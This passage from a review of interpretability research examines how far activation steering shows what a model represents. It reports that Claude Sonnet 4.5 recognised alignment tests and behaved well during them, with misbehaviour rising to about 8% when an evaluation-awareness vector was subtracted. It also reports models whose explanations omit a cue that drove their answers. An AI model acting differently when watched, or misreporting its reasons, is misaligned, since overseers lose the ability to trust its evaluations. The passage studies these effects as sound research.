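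Le and Le compared the steered and unsteered models on the same altered question, to separate a failure of steering from a change in what the model would have answered anyway. The share of cases in which steering still favoured the intended answer, by any amount, fell by up to 64%. The effect of steering also shrank on nearly every question where it had worked.

The paper's figures for the probability of the intended answer do not separate changes in the steering effect from changes in the model's underlying answer. For conscientiousness on Qwen3-14B, one steering method raised the probability from 0.81 to 0.87 on the original questions, but it fell to 0.21 after the alterations. That drop is eleven times as large as the gain from steering, so most of it probably came from the model's underlying answer. The search also stopped once the probability was below 0.3, which helps explain why so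 many final values are close to 0.25.

Deliberately chosen wording is a severe test, so the results set a lower bound on how well steering works on altered questions. Ordinary typing errors would probably do less damage. The lower bound is the relevant figure if users have a reason to defeat the steering. For other uses, a researcher would learn more from a random sample of real rephrasings.

The altered questions also changed which layer looked best for steering. Le and Le scored each layer with LayerNavigator, which measures how clearly the layer's activations separate examples of the trait from counterexamples, and how well individual pairs of examples agree on the direction between them. When they reran it on the altered examples, the highest-scoring layer moved by up to 17 positions.

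A shift of that size shows poor rank stability, but it would be harmless if both layers steered equally well. Le and Le found more direct evidence of a problem when they built new steering vectors from altered examples. For two of the four methods, the new vectors recovered some of the lost effect on the medium-sized and large models. But LayerNavigator consistently failed to pick the layer where these vectors worked best, so a researcher would have had to steer at each layer and compare the results to find it.

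## Whether reliable control shows what a unit represents

Intervening on a unit can reliably produce the chosen output on new prompts, at a usable dose and without damaging the text, even if the model itself does not use that unit to represent the concept. The intervention may work from outside, as pushing a car from behind moves it without using the engine. A vector that makes replies polite, for example, may not be the model's own variable for politeness.

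Interpretability researchers disagree about how much this matters. Pragmatists hold that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. Their critics reply that a variable can reliably change the output when a researcher adjusts it without being the one from which the model computes that output. A researcher who assumes it is the same variable won't know when adjusting it will stop working.

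### A handle that was good enough

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind sets out the pragmatists' position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which have objective results and are close enough to the real goal that success would be evidence of progress towards it.

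The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a complete account of how the model detects a test. Nanda adds that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

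The DeepMind team also reports that classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features mostly did not hold up better on unfamiliar data. The team had expected them to, because people can interpret the features.

### What steering can establish

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the opposing case in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They rely on computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which sorts causal questions into three levels by the evidence needed to answer them. The table applies the hierarchy to politeness.

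| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict whether the reply is polite? | Politeness is decodable from the layer | Whether the layer computes politeness |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how polite replies are? | Edits here affect politeness under the tested conditions | Whether this is the model's own mechanism, and whether the edit works on new kinds of prompt |
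| Counterfactual | For this particular rude reply, what change to the activations would have made it polite? | That change would have worked on this run | Whether it would work on other inputs |

Evidence from one level does not settle a question at the next. Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A researcher can rerun the same prompt through a neural network with a different activation and see what happens, but it is difficult to decide what to hold fixed. If politeness normally changes along with other internal variables, the researcher has to say whether those should change too. Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem the conditions under which patching answers a true counterfactual question.

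One of their case studies concerns steering. Suppose that adding a vector v to the activations h at dose α changes how polite the replies are, so that

p(reply | do(h := h + αv)) varies with α

This intervention-level evidence shows that v can be used to control politeness. The claim that the model represents politeness along v is stronger, because it requires v to correspond to an internal variable that the model uses to compute how polite to be. Control could work even without such a correspondence, since v might mix politeness with other concepts, be one of many vectors that work equally well, or affect politeness through a shortcut that the model does not normally use.

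Joshi and colleagues name three further kinds of evidence that would support the stronger claim. The vector should keep working on other data distributions, its effect should be confined to a specific part of the activation space, and interventions on it should combine properly with the model's other computations. For example, raising a politeness variable and switching the output language to French should together produce polite French.

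They also ran a pilot study of how often researchers' wording goes beyond their evidence. Of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as claiming a higher level than the method supported. They assigned levels partly by mapping verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto the hierarchy, so the figure measures loose wording, not false findings.

### Different vectors, same behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, develop the point about uniqueness. For small doses, steering changes the logits by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian, as in Shafran and Geva's derivation. If J has no response to some other vector v₀, then

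J(v + v₀) = Jv + 0 = Jv

and the two steering vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect. There are infinitely many such pairs whenever J ignores at least one direction, so behaviour alone can't show which vector is the model's own.

Their experiments support this less strongly than the algebra does. They steered a Llama and a Qwen model for five traits, including formality and sentiment, then added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector. The trait scores changed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But the added vectors had a length of 1, so they would make little difference if the steering vector was much longer. In another test, two vectors for sentiment pointed in largely opposite directions but gave similar scores. That could also happen if neither vector had much effect.

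J depends on the context, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another. Suppose the activation has two coordinates and the margin responds to them at rates of 1 and 0 on every tested prompt. The steering vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) both raise the margin by 1, so no test on those prompts can tell them apart. On a new prompt where the rates are 1 and −1, the first vector still raises the margin by 1, but the second lowers it by 2. Shafran and Geva's finding that the sensitive directions change with the context suggests this could happen in real models.

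### Many explanations for one small network

The same problem affects explanations of how a network computes its answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They first trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

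They first looked for circuits that could do the task with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then counted the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates without contradicting the activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks for "A but not B" or "B but not A". For each algorithm, they searched for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They tested each match by setting the neurons to the values for a chosen result and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. This test specifies the output before intervening, as a test of manipulability should. But 159 matches passed perfectly,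 including some for each algorithm, so the test could not show which algorithm the network used.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. The median number of circuit readings was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, although the reduction was no longer significant beyond four gates. A larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

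These counts overstate the uncertainty about what the network computes, because they treat two explanations as incompatible even when they place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four input combinations, which leaves few ways to tell the explanations apart. Language models receive far more varied inputs, which might rule out many of the alternatives. They don't rule out all of them, since Yavuz found separate sets of neurons in language models that could each change the same answer.

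Méloux and colleagues leave several responses open. Researchers could accept more than one explanation and judge each by how well it helps them predict and control the network. They could add stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in these experiments. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. A unique explanation may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different entities but predict the same results.

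Méloux and colleagues use a dispute about distributed alignment search, the method that did best at finding variables in the MIB benchmark, to show how much depends on the goal. Critics warned that such interventions can work by activating a dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, partly, that the method's explanations can still be used to predict and control the model. Both sides can be right, because the critics were asking about the mechanism, while the defenders were asking whether the explanations are useful.

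Some of the same researchers have since taken the pragmatic side. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) accept that explanations are useful models for prediction and control, but want researchers to test them statistically against alternatives. The minimum test they propose is to run the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. They argue that uniqueness matters in practice because explanations that fit the observed data equally well can make very different predictions on unseen data.

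### Comparing a handle with a known answer

To check whether a handle matches what the model should be tracking, a researcher needs an independent record of the right answer. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, gets one from hidden Markov models, which move randomly between hidden states and emit a visible token at each step. Anyone who knows the process can calculate the posterior, which is the exact probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

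Erramilli trained a small transformer on tokens from two independent processes. A controller was meant to steer the state of one process, the target, and leave the other, a nuisance state, alone. It repeatedly estimated the target state, compared the estimate with a desired value, and adjusted the activations to reduce the difference. Across ten estimation methods, those with larger errors also gave worse control, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

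But the handle could control the target well without being specific to it. Erramilli mixed half of the nuisance state into both the estimate and the direction of the edit. The mixed handle still reduced the target's mean squared error from 25.02 to 4.81, 94% of the improvement achieved with the exact target alone. It also more than doubled movement in the nuisance state, from 0.037 to 0.079, which a researcher who measured only the target would have missed.

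In some cases, a probe trained on the transformer's activations controlled the target slightly better than the exact posterior did. Erramilli suggests that the probe was closer to the transformer's actual state, which is what the controller edits. If so, an accurate description of the outside process can be a less accurate description of the model. The result doesn't show that misdescribing the model's state improves control.

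### Does the model compute from the edited value?

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, use a more direct test. If an edit changes a variable that the model uses, later steps should start from the new value. Suppose a model is tracking a bit, and a researcher changes the model's internal value for it from 0 to 1. If the next instruction is to flip the bit, the model should answer 0, and if the instruction is to leave it alone, the model should answer 1. An edit that only pushed the output towards 1 would make the model answer 1 in both cases.

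Shih and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers altered the model's internal representation of this bit without changing the written text, then checked the next state. A Qwen model continued from the edited value in 80% of test cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of equal rank. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match. A Mistral model gave similar results. This is good evidence that the edit reached a variable the models used, though the researchers had trained the models to write it down.

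They then tested function vectors on ordinary language tasks. Each prompt contained examples with the answers shuffled, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish for "cat". The intervention was meant to restore the correct task. As a reference, they patched in activations from a correct prompt at the final token, in the chosen layer and every later one. The table shows how much the intervention increased the margin for the correct answer, as a share of the increase from this reference.

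| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at its usual size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Other directions of the same size | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

At its usual size, the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so it worked without recreating the activation that the model normally has at that layer. In Qwen, three other directions worked better than the task's own vector, although a random direction worked much worse. In Llama, only the task's own vector worked, which shows that an effect can be specific to a direction without reproducing the model's natural state.

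Shih and colleagues tested one task, one layer and one token position per model, and chose settings where steering worked well. The model's natural representation of the task might be spread over several positions or layers, and a patch at one place would then fail even if the representation were real. Their results therefore show what the function vector did not do at that site, but they don't explain how it produced the answer.

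A further test kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not, and part of it stayed tied to the old label. If steering had changed an abstract "correct answer" variable, its effect should have followed the new labels too.

### Scrambling the variable

Ordinary language tasks rarely have an exact posterior or a known update rule. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard of evidence that requires neither. A researcher repeats the analysis with a control that matches the original as closely as possible but carries no information about the variable. Only the amount by which the original effect exceeds the control's effect counts as evidence for that variable.

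To test whether models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it, Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions claiming that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. With this cue, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned the cue.

Patching activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the model's predictions by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run with a different cue moved them by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from patching in activations of any kind rather than from information about the cue.

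Eftekharizadeh also found a direction from which one could recover which option the cue named. In Llama-3.2-3B, it explained about 95% of the variation in held-out data. Removing it shifted the model's predictions by 0.28% of the shift caused by actually changing the cue. It had a larger effect than random directions matched to the typical spread of activations, which many researchers would accept as a sufficient control. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the cue labels, and calculated

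share not specific to the cue = |effect of scrambled direction| / |effect of cue direction|

The share was between 61% and 76%. The standard requires the upper end of the share's confidence interval to be below 50%, so the claim failed.

The control must also change the activations by about as much as the real edit does. Removing two directions of equal length can change an activation by very different amounts, depending on how much of the activation lies along each. For Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled and real edits were similar in size. Llama-3.2-1B passed the test in a different intervention, but the real edit was roughly three times as large as the scrambled one. Eftekharizadeh reports this imbalance along with the pass, and doesn't treat the result as clean evidence that the model uses the cue.

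Failing the test means only that the claim is "not established", because the model could use the cue through some other route. The effects were also tiny, and an intervention that achieves 0.28% of the natural change does not provide reliable control. The study therefore shows how to expose a weak claim about representation, but it provides little evidence about how interventions with strong effects would do on the test.

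### When a handle is enough

People don't need to know how a unit controls a model's behavior if they can check the result each time they use it. With Liu's language neuron, for example, anyone can see whether a reply is in Chinese, so the operator would notice if the neuron failed on a new prompt. Joshi and colleagues accept that steering may only require finding the part of the activation space that holds a group of related concepts, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the individual variables.

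A handle can cause problems when new inputs break a connection that held in the data used to build it. If every positive example is about holidays and every negative one is about illness, a vector built from them may change the topic as well as the sentiment. Tests on similar examples would not reveal this. The changed labels in Shih and colleagues' experiment broke a different connection, between the right answer and the word that expresses it.

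Joshi and colleagues cite several failures of this kind, including knowledge edits that revert when someone rephrases the question and steering vectors that become miscalibrated on unfamiliar data. These cases show that interventions that work on familiar inputs can fail on new ones, but not that knowing the mechanism would have prevented the failures. Showing that would require comparing a handle with an identified variable on the same new inputs.

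Both sides can also cite the poor results of sparse-autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data as support. The DeepMind team concludes that interpretable features did not bring the expected robustness, and that a practical test was needed to reveal this. Joshi and colleagues respond that the training data did not determine which features should generalise. That reply is informative only if researchers can specify beforehand what conditions the data must meet. Otherwise they could explain any failure afterwards by saying that the right variable had not been identified.

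The pragmatists' main example depends partly on what the vector represents. Anthropic's researchers used it to measure how often the model would misbehave if it did not recognise the test, and they had no independent way to check the resulting 8%. The figure is a good estimate only if subtracting the vector suppressed recognition of the test and did not cause misbehaviour in some other way. As a scrambled control, researchers could shuffle the labels marking which prompts were tests, build a second vector by the same procedure, and subtract it with an edit of the same size. If misbehaviour rose just as much, the 8% would reflect the disturbance caused by the edit and not the model's behaviour outside tests.
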